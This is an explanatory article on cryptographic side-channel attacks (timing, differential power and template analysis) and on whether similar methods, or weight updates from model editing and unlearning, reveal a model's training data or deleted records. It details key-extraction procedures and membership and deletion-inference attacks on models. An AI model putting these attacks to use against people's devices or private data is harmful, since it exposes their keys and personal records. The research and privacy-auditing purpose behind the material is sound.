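# Side-Channel Analysis and Weight Updates: What Timing and Power Attacks Imply for Detecting Deleted or Edited Training Data

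## What are a side channel, a model edit and machine unlearning?

A side channel is any source of information about a secret other than the specified inputs and outputs of the system that holds it. The term comes from cryptography, where the secret is usually a key and the classic side channels are the time a device takes to encrypt something and the power it draws while doing so. A household electricity meter can also be a side channel. It is mounted outside for billing, but a passer-by who glances at it every day for a month can work out when the family gets up and which week it spent away.

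Cryptographers arrived at the idea of a side channel by separating a cipher from the machine that runs it. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, by Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues, notes that one can regard a cipher as a mathematical function from input numbers to output numbers, or as a concrete implementation of that function in a chip or program. Traditional codebreaking attacks the mathematics, so its results hold for every implementation. The paper defines a side-channel attack as one in which an attacker can "use some additional information leaked from the implementation of a cryptographic function" to break it. The leak typically concerns the cipher's internal state, meaning the intermediate values it computes but does not normally output.

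The extra information can greatly reduce the amount of data an attacker needs. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared two attacks on DES, then the standard American cipher. The best mathematical attack needed just under 64 terabytes of text encrypted under a single key. An attack that caused faults in the chip needed 50 to 200 blocks of ciphertext, which at eight bytes a block is less than two kilobytes. However, the second attack works only on a chip in which the attacker can cause the right faults.

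*Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2003) applies the same contrast to security proofs. Theoretical cryptography considers only abstract computation, so its proofs hold against an attacker who works with the abstract function. They do not cover an attacker who also observes the electromagnetic fields or power consumption of a physical machine. Micali and Reyzin regard some such leakage as inherent in running any cryptographic algorithm. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, has a similar definition of a side channel, which covers a program's "non-functional characteristics", such as running time, and the "indirect coincidental effects" of the hardware while the program is executing.

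### Weights, updates and rank

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A vector is a list of numbers, which might represent the word the model has just read, and a weight matrix is a table of numbers called weights. The computer calculates each entry of the result by multiplying one row of the matrix entry by entry with the input vector and adding up the products. A large language model has billions of weights in many such matrices, arranged in layers, and these weights store whatever information the model has about the world. A snapshot is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment.

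Training sets the weights by small corrections. The trainer shows the model an example and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the model's prediction was. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

W_new = W_old − η · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training consists of a very large number of these steps.

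A weight update, also called a parameter delta, is the weights after a change minus the weights before it: ΔW = W′ − W. It can result from one gradient step or a month of further training. An observer who has only the two sets of weights can compute the total change but has no record of the steps that produced it.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding. A matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (−3, −6, −9) has rank one because every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), and anyone who has the matrix can read that direction from any row. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, but if an update to it has rank one, two lists of 4,096 numbers determine every entry of the update.

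A weight update tends to have low rank when only a few inputs cause it. For a single input vector x passing through a single matrix, the gradient is a column of error signals multiplied by x written as a row. Each row of the gradient is therefore a multiple of x, so the update in effect contains the direction of x. With a thousand inputs, the gradient is a sum of a thousand such matrices, so its rank goes up and the inputs' directions become much harder to tell apart.

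### Why people change trained models, and how

Much of the demand for machine unlearning comes from privacy law. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, interpret the European Union's GDPR, Canada's PIPEDA and the California Consumer Privacy Act as requiring a company to remove a person's data from its trained models as well as its databases. The GDPR's article on erasure does not mention models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data-protection rights in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part in the exercise behind that report, according to the law firm Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*.

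Copyright holders also create demand for unlearning, since a developer who trained on a book without permission may have to remove its influence. Outdated or incorrect training data is another reason to unlearn, and *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions healthcare, navigation and forensics as fields where such data makes a model unsafe. Developers may also find that somebody planted malicious examples in the training set.

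One remedy is model editing, which means changing selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about a chosen fact. The common approach is to find the layers that store the fact and alter only those. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, describe it as follows. When the model reads a question about Alice, the last piece of her name produces a particular internal activation at the layer in question. This is the key vector, k (it has nothing to do with a cryptographic key). The matrix W turns k into a value vector v = Wk, from which the later layers produce the old answer. The editor works out a different value vector, v\*, that leads to the desired answer, and then looks for an update that satisfies

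(W + ΔW) k = v\*

Many matrices would produce the desired edit, and the editor chooses one that disturbs the model's other knowledge as little as possible. ROME, a widely used method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, uses an exact formula to compute a rank-one ΔW for a single fact, without retraining. Sun and colleagues consider this way of editing a leading candidate for protecting privacy with little computation, because it is easy to interpret and adds no computation when the model is run afterwards.

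Machine unlearning has a more demanding goal, which is to remove the influence of chosen training data, called the forget set, from a model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success by comparison with a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining twice gives two different models, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution as retraining.

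Retraining is the obvious exact method, and an expensive one. Liu and colleagues describe cheaper exact techniques, which limit how much of the data the retraining has to touch. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate retraining and accepts some remaining distance between the distributions. A popular way to state the tolerance comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any single record can affect a result. Write Θ′ for the unlearned model and Θ_R for the retrained one. For every set S of possible models,

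Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart, and at zero the unlearning is exact.

A developer cannot simply look up what a record contributed to the weights and subtract it because, as Wang and colleagues explain, training is incremental. Each example changes the model that later examples act on, so a record's contribution spreads into the contributions of everything that came after. Approximate unlearning methods can also damage the model, sometimes badly if the forget set is large.

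Editing a model is different from unlearning, though Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers call both "unlearning". Overwriting Alice's phone number changes an answer, but it does not turn the model into one that never trained on her record. Neither does teaching the model to decline questions about her, although both changes would pass a test that only asks for the number. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues is less strict and lists the removal of "unwanted capabilities or knowledge" among the uses of unlearning. The stricter definition has the advantage that a claim of deletion could in principle be checked against a baseline, the retrained model.

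### What an observer may want to learn

Suppose a company edits its model so that it no longer gives out Alice's phone number. An observer might want to find out whether anyone changed the model (detection), whether the change concerned Alice (identification), or what the number was (reconstruction). How hard each of these is depends on the information and access the observer has.

An attacker with both snapshots can easily detect an edit by comparing the two files byte by byte, but the comparison doesn't reveal that the edit concerns Alice. Nearly all the difficulty is in identifying what was edited. Once the attacker knows the subject and the question, reconstruction is easy because, as Sun and colleagues note, they can put that question to the old model. With only the edited snapshot, detection is itself a research problem, and the attacker has no old model to query. *The Tokens Remember*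 (2026) addresses this harder case and deliberately combines detection with reconstruction, because detection alone would establish only that an edit had occurred, and reconstruction would otherwise require knowing in advance which facts to target.

In unlearning research, the oldest of these tasks is called membership inference, which means using a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) introduced deletion inference, which involves the models before and after a deletion. In their basic version, the attacker receives two records, knows that the developer deleted exactly one of them, and has to say which. Gao and colleagues compare this known deletion to redaction in a document, where any reader can see that something is missing.

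An attacker could use membership inference alone to look for the record that was in the first model's training data but not in the second's. With both models, the attacker can also compare their outputs directly. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) uses the differences between these outputs to improve on membership inference against the original model.

In deletion reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover some or all of a deleted record's content without being given a set of records to choose from. Gao and colleagues show that an attack which can do this can also be used for deletion inference. In a version of their deliberately artificial example, a model reveals the sum of the salaries in its training data, which is 210,000 before one record is deleted and 160,000 afterwards. Either total alone reveals little about any one employee, but the difference between them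 is the deleted salary, 50,000. Gao and colleagues assume an ideal deletion, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch on the remaining data. The record is still exposed because two versions of the model exist.

Many published results fall between identification and full reconstruction because the attacker works from a candidate pool, a list of possible answers. Sun and colleagues assume a pool of subjects and question templates that contains the right ones. This can be realistic, since an attacker may well have a list of likely names. But a high success rate then measures how well a method picks the right entry from a list, and the length of the list matters because guessing between two candidates succeeds half the time.

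### Who can see what

Most people use a model as a hosted service. They send it text and get back text, or sometimes the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which are much more informative. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access. The weights stay on the provider's computers, where staff and perhaps an auditor can see them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. *The Tokens Remember* assumes an observer who has one such release and can inspect its parameters and internal activations while running it. This access would help both a criminal looking for deleted personal data and a regulator checking that a company had honoured a deletion request.

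An observer may also have access to two successive versions of a model. Users of a hosted service get this simply by querying it before and after an update and keeping the answers. With open weights, the observer has to download each release, and a developer who publishes a corrected model cannot recall copies of the old one.

Papers define the usual labels for these situations differently. For Sun and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the weights from before and after the edit and knows the editing algorithm, while a grey-box attacker sees only the models' output probabilities. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and a black-box attacker can only query the model. Sun and colleagues' definitions fit weight updates better, because the attacker doesn't have the deleted or edited data.

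Sun and colleagues also call the weight update a side channel, though whether the term fits is debatable. Power draw is a byproduct of encryption and has to be measured while the device is running. A weight update is the intended product of an edit or a deletion, and anyone who has the files can copy and examine them at any time. Still, the developer made the update to correct the model, so anything it reveals about Alice is unintentional. It is an open question whether side-channel analysis, which was developed for incidental physical signals, applies to a file that someone produced on purpose.

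## How do timing and power measurements reveal a cryptographic key?

Timing and power measurements reveal a key one small piece at a time. The attacker guesses a bit or a byte of the key, predicts how that guess would affect the device's running time or power draw, and compares the prediction with many measurements. A correct guess accounts for some of the variation in the measurements, while a wrong guess accounts for almost none. Because the attacker can test each piece separately, a longer key adds only a little work.

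### Timing attacks

An early timing attack recovered passwords on the TENEX operating system, but according to Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, cryptographers became widely aware of the danger only through a paper by Paul Kocher. Kocher (1996), in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, considered ciphers whose secret operation is

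R = y^x mod n

Here y is a message that an eavesdropper can see, n is a public number, x is the secret key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n.

The key x can have hundreds of digits, so a computer cannot multiply y by itself x times. Instead, it goes through the binary digits (bits) of x. At each bit it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by y. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary. To compute y¹³, the computer starts with y for the first bit, then computes y² and then y³ for the second, y⁶ for the third, and y¹² and then y¹³ for the fourth. The third bit is 0, so at that step it squares without multiplying.

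A key with more 1s therefore takes longer, so the running time can reveal roughly how many 1s there are. It can also reveal more than that, because the time for a multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied, and these depend on the message and on all the key bits so far. Some messages take slightly longer than others under the same key, and which ones do depends on the key.

Suppose the attacker already knows the first few bits. For any message, they can compute the device's running result at that point. If the next bit is 1, the device will multiply this result by y. Kocher first imagines a machine on which a few multiplications take longer than an entire normal exponentiation. The attacker works out which messages would trigger one of these slow multiplications if the next bit were 1. If the machine processes any of those messages quickly, the bit must be 0. If it is slow every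 time, the bit is probably 1.

On real machines the differences are much smaller. Kocher timed the RSAREF software toolkit on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. One multiplication averaged about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. A whole exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235. The attacker has to find the few microseconds of variation from one step in a total that also varies with several hundred other operations.

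Kocher's solution uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The total time is

T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t₍w−1₎

where tᵢ is the time for the step that handles bit i, w is the number of bits, and e is measurement error. The attacker guesses a bit, simulates that step for every message, and subtracts the predicted time from each measured total. The times of different steps are nearly independent, so their variances add up. Subtracting a correctly predicted step removes its share of the variance. After a wrong guess, the attacker subtracts times that have nothing to do with what the device did, which adds variance. If 100 steps remain and each contributes one unit of variance, a correct guess brings the total down to 99 and a wrong one raises it to 101. The attacker tries both values of the bit and keeps the one with the smaller variance.

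A difference of two units in a hundred is hard to see with only a few messages. For 250 timings, Kocher calculated that the correct guess would give the smaller variance 84% of the time, and in his test it did so in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. An attack takes well over a hundred steps, so this error rate would be too high if the attacker couldn't detect mistakes. But after one wrong guess, all the attacker's simulated values are wrong, so no later guess reduces the variance, and the attacker knows to go back. The comparison also becomes easier as the attacker accounts for more of the total. RSAREF processes the key two bits at a time, so the attacker tests four possibilities at each step and, apart from wasted guesses, does only about four times as much computing as the victim.

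Programmers have known about timing attacks for thirty years, but they still accidentally write code with variable running times. Bernstein and colleagues examined Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which NIST has standardised. In Kyber's official code, no branch or memory access depended on the secret, but the code divided secret numbers by 3,329. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, usually turn such a division into a multiplication. However, a common setting for making programs smaller causes compilers to use the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some inputs. By timing the responses to specially constructed messages, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the secret key in ten out of ten trials on each of two small processors. One attack took less than four minutes, and the other took between two and four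 hours. The maintainers of the affected software quickly fixed it.

### Reading a key from one power trace

A timing attack gets one measurement from each run, while a power attack can get thousands because the attacker can measure power draw throughout the computation. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) describes placing a small resistor in a device's power or ground connection and recording the voltage across it. Sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second produces a trace of 5,000 readings. Equipment that could sample this fast cost less than $400 at the time.

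A chip's power draw depends on the data it handles because its transistors use power when they switch. Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan (1999), in *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards*, measured this effect on a typical smart card, a plastic card with a small built-in processor. When the card fetched a byte (eight bits) from memory, the byte replaced the previous values on the eight wires connecting the memory to the processor. Each additional wire that changed between 0 and 1 raised the measured voltage pulse by about 6.5 millivolts.

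In simple power analysis, the attacker reads information directly from one power trace or by comparing two. This works well on the exponentiation described above if squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of power. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) shows a trace from a device decrypting with RSA, on which squarings appear as low bumps and multiplications as taller ones. A low bump followed by a tall one means that the key bit is 1, and a low bump alone means that it is 0. The attacker can therefore read the key from left to right without using statistics.

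Simple power analysis works only when differences in power draw stand out from the noise. Programmers can hide many of these differences by having the device carry out the same sequence of operations whatever the key is. The values the device processes still affect its power draw, but often too little to distinguish from the effects of the chip's other activity.

### Averaging thousands of traces

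Differential power analysis finds these small effects by averaging. The attacker records many traces while the device uses the same key on different inputs, and then guesses a small part of the key. Given the guess and the input, the attacker can predict one bit that the device must have computed on the way. The selection function sorts the traces into two groups according to this predicted bit, and the attacker compares the averages of the groups at each moment j:

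Δ[j] = (average reading at j where the predicted bit is 1) − (average reading at j where it is 0)

If the guess is right, the groups differ in a bit that the device handled, and Δ spikes at the moments it handled that bit. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and Δ stays near zero.

The 2011 introduction by Kocher and colleagues works through an attack on AES-128, a version of the standard cipher AES with a 16-byte key. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255. At the start of encryption, the device combines each byte X of the message with the corresponding byte K of the key by an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), which yields a 1 wherever the bits of the two bytes differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box:

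I = S[X ⊕ K]

The attacker knows X and the table S, so they can predict I from a guess for K. The example uses the last bit of I as the selection function.

Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces of a smart card encrypting random messages with one key. They knew the key, so they could first check whether the card leaked anything. From each trace, they took the reading (on a scale from 0 to 255) at the moment the card looked up the first byte in the S-box, then sorted the traces by the true value of the last bit. The mean reading was 116.9 when the bit was 1 (standard deviation 10.7) and 121.9 when it was 0 (standard deviation 9.7).

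A single trace is not enough to identify its group. The means are 5.0 units apart, about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. Guessing 1 for every reading below the midpoint and 0 for every reading above it would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The averages are much more precise. With about 2,000 traces in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

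√(10.7²/2,000 + 9.7²/2,000) ≈ 0.32

The gap of 5.0 is about 15 standard errors. An attacker who examines thousands of moments for each of 256 guesses should expect a few differences of four or five standard errors by chance, but none as large as 15.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, while the real gap stays the same. An effect a tenth as large would therefore need a hundred times as many traces to stand out as clearly. In the 1999 paper's analysis, the contribution to the difference from any part of the signal unrelated to the predicted bit likewise falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of traces. With enough traces, the method can therefore detect differences far smaller than the noise in any single trace.

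If the attacker guesses a wrong value for K, they look up the wrong entry in the S-box for each message, and its last bit matches the true one only about half the time. Both groups then contain roughly equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so both averages are near 119.4 and the gap of 5.0 disappears. Kocher and colleagues computed Δ for all 256 possible values of the first key byte. The correct value, 103, produced large spikes. The results they show for 101, 102, 104 and 105 are nearly flat or have much smaller spikes. Because the S-box scrambles the numbers, a guess that is off by one is no better than one that is further off.

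The attacker also does not need to know in advance when the card handles the bit, because the calculation covers every moment of the trace. In the AES example, the first spike appears when the card computes the S-box output, and more follow as it processes the bit further. By the second round of encryption, the spikes have disappeared because the cipher has mixed the bit with many others.

Wrong guesses can produce misleading spikes. If a wrong guess predicts the bit correctly in a fraction p of cases, the expected gap is (2p − 1) times the true one, which is zero only when p is one half. Kocher and colleagues give an extreme example from DES, the predecessor of AES. For one output bit of one S-box, a particular wrong guess predicts the bit incorrectly for 60 of the 64 possible inputs, producing a spike seven-eighths as high as the real one but in the opposite direction. An attacker could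 mistake this spike for the real one, but the pattern of false spikes can be calculated from the cipher's published tables, and Kocher and colleagues recommend using it as an additional check.

### From 2¹²⁸ keys to 4,096 guesses

AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Getting part of the key right doesn't help an attacker who sees only the ciphertext. Every byte of the ciphertext depends on every byte of the key, so a key with 15 correct bytes and one wrong byte produces output that looks as random as that of a completely wrong key.

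The power trace exposes the computation before this mixing happens. The first S-box output depends on only one byte of the message and one byte of the key. The attacker can therefore test all 256 values of the first key byte, keep the one with the largest spikes, and repeat this for the other 15 bytes, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests in total. The attacker can use the same 4,000 traces for every byte because each trace contains all 16 lookups.

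Standaert's *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks* describes this divide-and-conquer strategy as the basis of side-channel attacks. Only the size of the pieces changes from cipher to cipher. In DES, six key bits enter each of eight S-boxes. The 1999 attack tests 64 values for each group of six bits to find 48 of the 56 key bits, then tries all 256 combinations of the last eight. Messerges and colleagues independently reproduced the attack with 1,300 traces. Their wrong guess also produced a few small spikes, but the correct guess produced spikes twice as high.

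By 1999 Kocher and colleagues had used these attacks to extract keys from almost 50 different products. In 2011 they reported an attack on a programmable chip. They recorded a single long trace while the chip encrypted one megabyte of data, then cut the trace into 65,536 segments, one for each encryption. Besides the trace, they needed only the ciphertext, and the attack took 125 seconds, including the measurement.

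Attackers can also measure the electromagnetic radiation from a chip and analyze it with the same statistical methods. The security laboratory NinjaLab used this radiation to copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. One step of the chip's signature calculation takes an amount of time that depends on secret data. A few minutes of measurements were enough, but the attack requires physical access to the device and expensive equipment. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group later worked to duplicate the attack after receiving a request to do so.

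### Learning the signal from a similar device

Averaging requires many traces made with the same key, and some systems never produce them. RC4, a cipher once common in wireless networks, uses the key to set up an internal table, then changes the table continually while it encrypts. In a well-designed system, the attacker may observe the setup only once. In *Template Attacks*, Chari, Rao and Rohatgi (2002) show that noise can hide the key's effect in a single trace of this setup. They subtracted one trace from another, and the difference was larger for two runs with the same key than for two runs with different keys.

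In a template attack, the attacker studies the noise beforehand on a second, identical device whose key they can set. The attacker runs this device many times with each possible value of a key byte, typically about a thousand times per value, and records the traces. They average the traces for each value i to get Mᵢ, then pick the N moments at which these averages differ most. For each value, they also compute the covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes how much the noise varies at each of these moments and how far the noise at different moments rises and falls together. The average and the covariance matrix form the template for that value.

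The attacker then records one trace S from the target and compares it with every template. If the key byte were i, the noise in the trace would be n = S − Mᵢ. The template gives the probability density of such noise:

pᵢ(n) = exp(−½ nᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ n) / √((2π)ᴺ |Σᵢ|)

The best guess for the key byte is the value of i for which this number is highest. That value would make the leftover noise look most like the noise on the practice device.

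Chari and colleagues used power readings from 42 moments for each byte of the RC4 key. When they treated the readings as independent, they misclassified as many as 35% of traces for key bytes that differed in only a few bits. With the covariances between readings included, they picked the right byte from a single trace 99.3% of the time on average, choosing among ten candidates selected to be hard to tell apart. They estimated a success rate of about 95% for a choice among all 256 values, which would be too low for a long key because the errors accumulate. They therefore suggest keeping several candidates for each byte and dropping the wrong ones later, when a longer stretch of the trace is available. After two bytes, a candidate with the wrong first byte survived in only one of about 16,000 traces.

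A learned model is also useful when the attacker has many traces. Standaert compares two attacks on the same DES device. The first assumes that power draw rises with the number of 1s in the value being processed, and it needs about 100 encryptions to reveal the correct key. The second uses templates and needs about 50.

Neural networks can now do much of the modelling. The attacker trains one on labelled traces from a device with known keys, and it learns which moments in a trace matter. *SoK* (Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek, 2025) reports that the best such attacks can break several targets with a single trace from each. Many earlier networks recovered one key byte at a time from a short, hand-picked section of the trace. Gammell and Roy trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to attack the full key at once from uncut traces (*A Simple Transformer Pipeline for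 Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, 2026). Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics processor.

### What the attacks need

All of these attacks depend on four conditions, though some can make do with less of one if they have more of another.

The device has to use the same secret repeatedly. Kocher points out that his timing attack fails if the system chooses a new exponent for each operation, because the attacker then can't combine measurements to recover any one exponent. A template attack can work with a single trace from the target, but only after the attacker has recorded thousands of runs on the practice device.

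Timing and power attacks need a measurable signal that depends on the secret. The signal can be very weak if the attacker can collect enough measurements. Chips still give off such signals. Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, found that the power draw of a programmable chip running AES depended on the data.

The attacker also needs a model of how the signal depends on the secret. For differential power analysis, it is enough to assume that the chip draws different amounts of power for a 0 and a 1, without knowing which draws more. (On the smart card in the AES example, the 0 did.) But to predict a bit, the attacker must know which cipher the device runs and the messages it receives or sends. A template attack replaces assumptions about power use with measurements, which require a device very similar to the target.

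Finally, the attacker must be able to confirm a guess about one piece of the secret at a time, and each piece must be small enough to try every value. A correct guess lowers the variance in the timing attack, produces a spike in differential power analysis, and has the highest probability in a template attack. After recovering every piece, the attacker can check the full key by encrypting a known message and comparing the result with the device's own ciphertext.

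## Do timing and power measurements reveal what a model was trained on?

Researchers have used timing and power measurements to guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Their best results for individual records, about four correct guesses in five, come from small test models measured while answering queries. Deleting a record also takes time and power, and for some deletion methods the running time depends on which record the developer removes.

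### Why familiar inputs can take less work

A timing or power attack can recover a key because the device stores it as a string of bits, but a model stores no list of its training examples. An observer has to infer whether an example was in the training data from the model's behaviour, usually from its confidence. Training pushes the model towards the right answer on every training example, so it tends to assign that answer a higher probability than it would on similar examples it wasn't trained on. Ordinary membership inference uses these output probabilities, and a provider can make that harder by returning only the final answer.

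In some models, confidence also determines how much computation the model does. A network with early exits computes a provisional answer partway through its layers. If its confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold, it stops there and saves the time and energy of running the remaining layers. Training examples tend to produce higher confidence, so they are more likely to exit early.

Selective routing can have a similar effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router chooses which of several sub-networks, called experts, will process each piece of the input. If the experts differ in size, the choice affects how long the computation takes. An observer who can measure the amount of computation may therefore learn something about the model's confidence, and from that something about whether the input was in the training data, without seeing the model's answers.

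### Timing a shared processor

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on an Intel server processor. Recent Xeon processors have a unit called AMX that multiplies matrices quickly. To save energy, the processor switches off parts of this unit when nothing is using it, and switching them back on takes time. One multiplication instruction took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been used and about 20,000 after a long idle period, with three intermediate levels at roughly 600, 6,000 and 9,000 cycles.

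The attacker in the membership experiment runs an ordinary program on the same processor core as the model and can submit inputs to the model. The program times its own matrix multiplications, which run faster if the model has recently used the core's matrix unit. Hiding the model's output probabilities, or even its answers, does not prevent this measurement.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the attack on a 24-layer transformer that exits after layer 12 if it is confident enough. They correctly guessed whether an example was in the training data 81% of the time, identifying 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. The paper also reports higher accuracies for detecting what a model did, rather than what it trained on. The researchers detected early exits with 99.72% accuracy in a small image classifier and 100% accuracy in a transformer. They also detected which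 of two experts a model used with 100% accuracy when one expert was at least eight layers deeper than the other. That accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, with a difference of two.

The gap between 100% for early exits and 81% for membership suggests that measurement was not the main source of error. The transformer was unsure about some of its training examples and confident about some examples it had never processed. Repeating the measurements would not correct these errors, because the same input would exit at the same place each time. In differential power analysis, by contrast, more traces do help.

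A false-positive rate of 16% is also a serious problem when few of the tested records were in the training set. If an observer tested 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training set, the attack would flag 78 of those 100 and 1,584 of the other 9,900 at the published rates. Fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct.

Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. The membership attack also works only if the model's workload depends on its confidence and the processor has an AMX unit. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular machine-learning libraries where AMX use could depend on the input or the model's state, and built working demonstrations for some of them.

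### Power traces from small chips

Power measurements can contain information about whether an input was in the training data even if the model performs the same operations on every input, because the values passing through a chip affect its power draw, as on a smart card. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, studied networks without early exits on two microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips used in appliances and sensors. The networks sorted images of 16 by 16 pixels into ten classes, and each had trained on 2,000 images.

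This attack requires much more access than GATEBLEED. The attacker must have physical possession of the device, submit an image to it and record its power draw. They must also know the network's architecture and the image's true class, and have a matching device and similar images. The method resembles a template attack. Sanjaya and Mishra trained four networks of their own, ran them on the matching device and collected 16,000 traces from images whose membership they knew. They then trained a classifier on these traces and applied it to the target.

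The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen training image a higher score than a randomly chosen other image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.9065, for a network trained on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs. At the standard threshold, the attack was right 83% of the time, identified 81% of the training images and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. At a stricter threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, it found about 20% of the training images. On networks trained to read handwritten digits, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.62, and accuracy was 51% to 58%.

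The difference is largely due to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. The CINIC-10 network classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new ones. Anyone who knew whether its answer was right could therefore guess with 87% accuracy whether an image was in the training set, which is more accurate than the power attack. The corresponding digit network classified all of its training images and 92% of new ones correctly, so a correct answer revealed little about whether an image was in the training set.

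Sanjaya and Mishra could recover the CINIC-10 network's predicted class from its power trace in 62% of cases, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common class. When they repeated the attack using only images that the network classified correctly, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Most of the signal therefore reflected whether the network was right, though some remained after they removed that difference.

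The power attack on the digit network weakened as the number of training images grew. On one of the chips, its AUC fell from 0.79 with 200 images to 0.57 with 5,000. The AUC of an attack using the network's output probabilities fell from 0.90 to 0.57 over the same range. So the power trace gave the attacker a way to exploit a weakness that the network already had when it generalised poorly, on a device that might not report its outputs.

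The difference between training images and others was clearest near the end of the computation, when the chip picks the class with the highest score. But removing this step from the traces barely lowered the AUC for the CINIC-10 network, from 0.9065 to 0.9060, so earlier steps evidently contained much of the same information. The AUC fell more, from 0.75 to 0.67, for a convolutional network (a common design for images) trained on the similar CIFAR-10 photographs.

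Some power attacks work without a probe. Sanjaya and Mishra describe work by Ehsan, Niu and Zhang (2026) on mobile devices, where early exits and similar energy-saving shortcuts produce patterns that an ordinary app can read through Android's own interfaces. This attack requires that the attacker has already added specially made examples to the training data.

### What processor counters show about unfamiliar text

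Many language models do the same amount of computation for every input of a given length, so they have no early exits to detect. Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *TRANSCOPE* that running time is nearly useless for such models, because it differed by no more than 1.2% between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They instead used performance counters, which are running totals that a processor keeps of events such as failed cache lookups. The observer here runs a downloaded model on their own machine and has permission to read the counters. This could be an auditor looking for evidence that a developer trained on copyrighted text.

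Kalyanapu and colleagues report 98% accuracy, with 1.5% false positives, in distinguishing inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. In their main experiment on language models, the first group was film reviews and the second was random sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. Telling these two groups apart is far easier than telling a review in the training set from one that the developer left out.

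Their explanation of the signal also suggests a limited use for it. The tokenizer divides text into tokens and gives each one a number, the position of its row in a large table in memory. Common tokens tend to have low numbers, so familiar text mostly uses rows that are close together, while unfamiliar or random text uses rows scattered across the table. The processor keeps a short list of recently used memory locations, and when a row is somewhere else, it has to do an extra lookup called a page-table walk. For one model with 110 million weights, random input caused about 14 more of these walks in a run of roughly 52 million clock cycles. The extra walks were too few to noticeably affect the total time, but the counters recorded them.

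Such a signal depends on the numbering of the tokens, which the developer fixes before training the model's weights. A text with common vocabulary would look familiar whether or not it was in the training set. A developer who deletes a record by adjusting the weights normally keeps the same tokenizer, so the deletion would not change the pattern of memory lookups.

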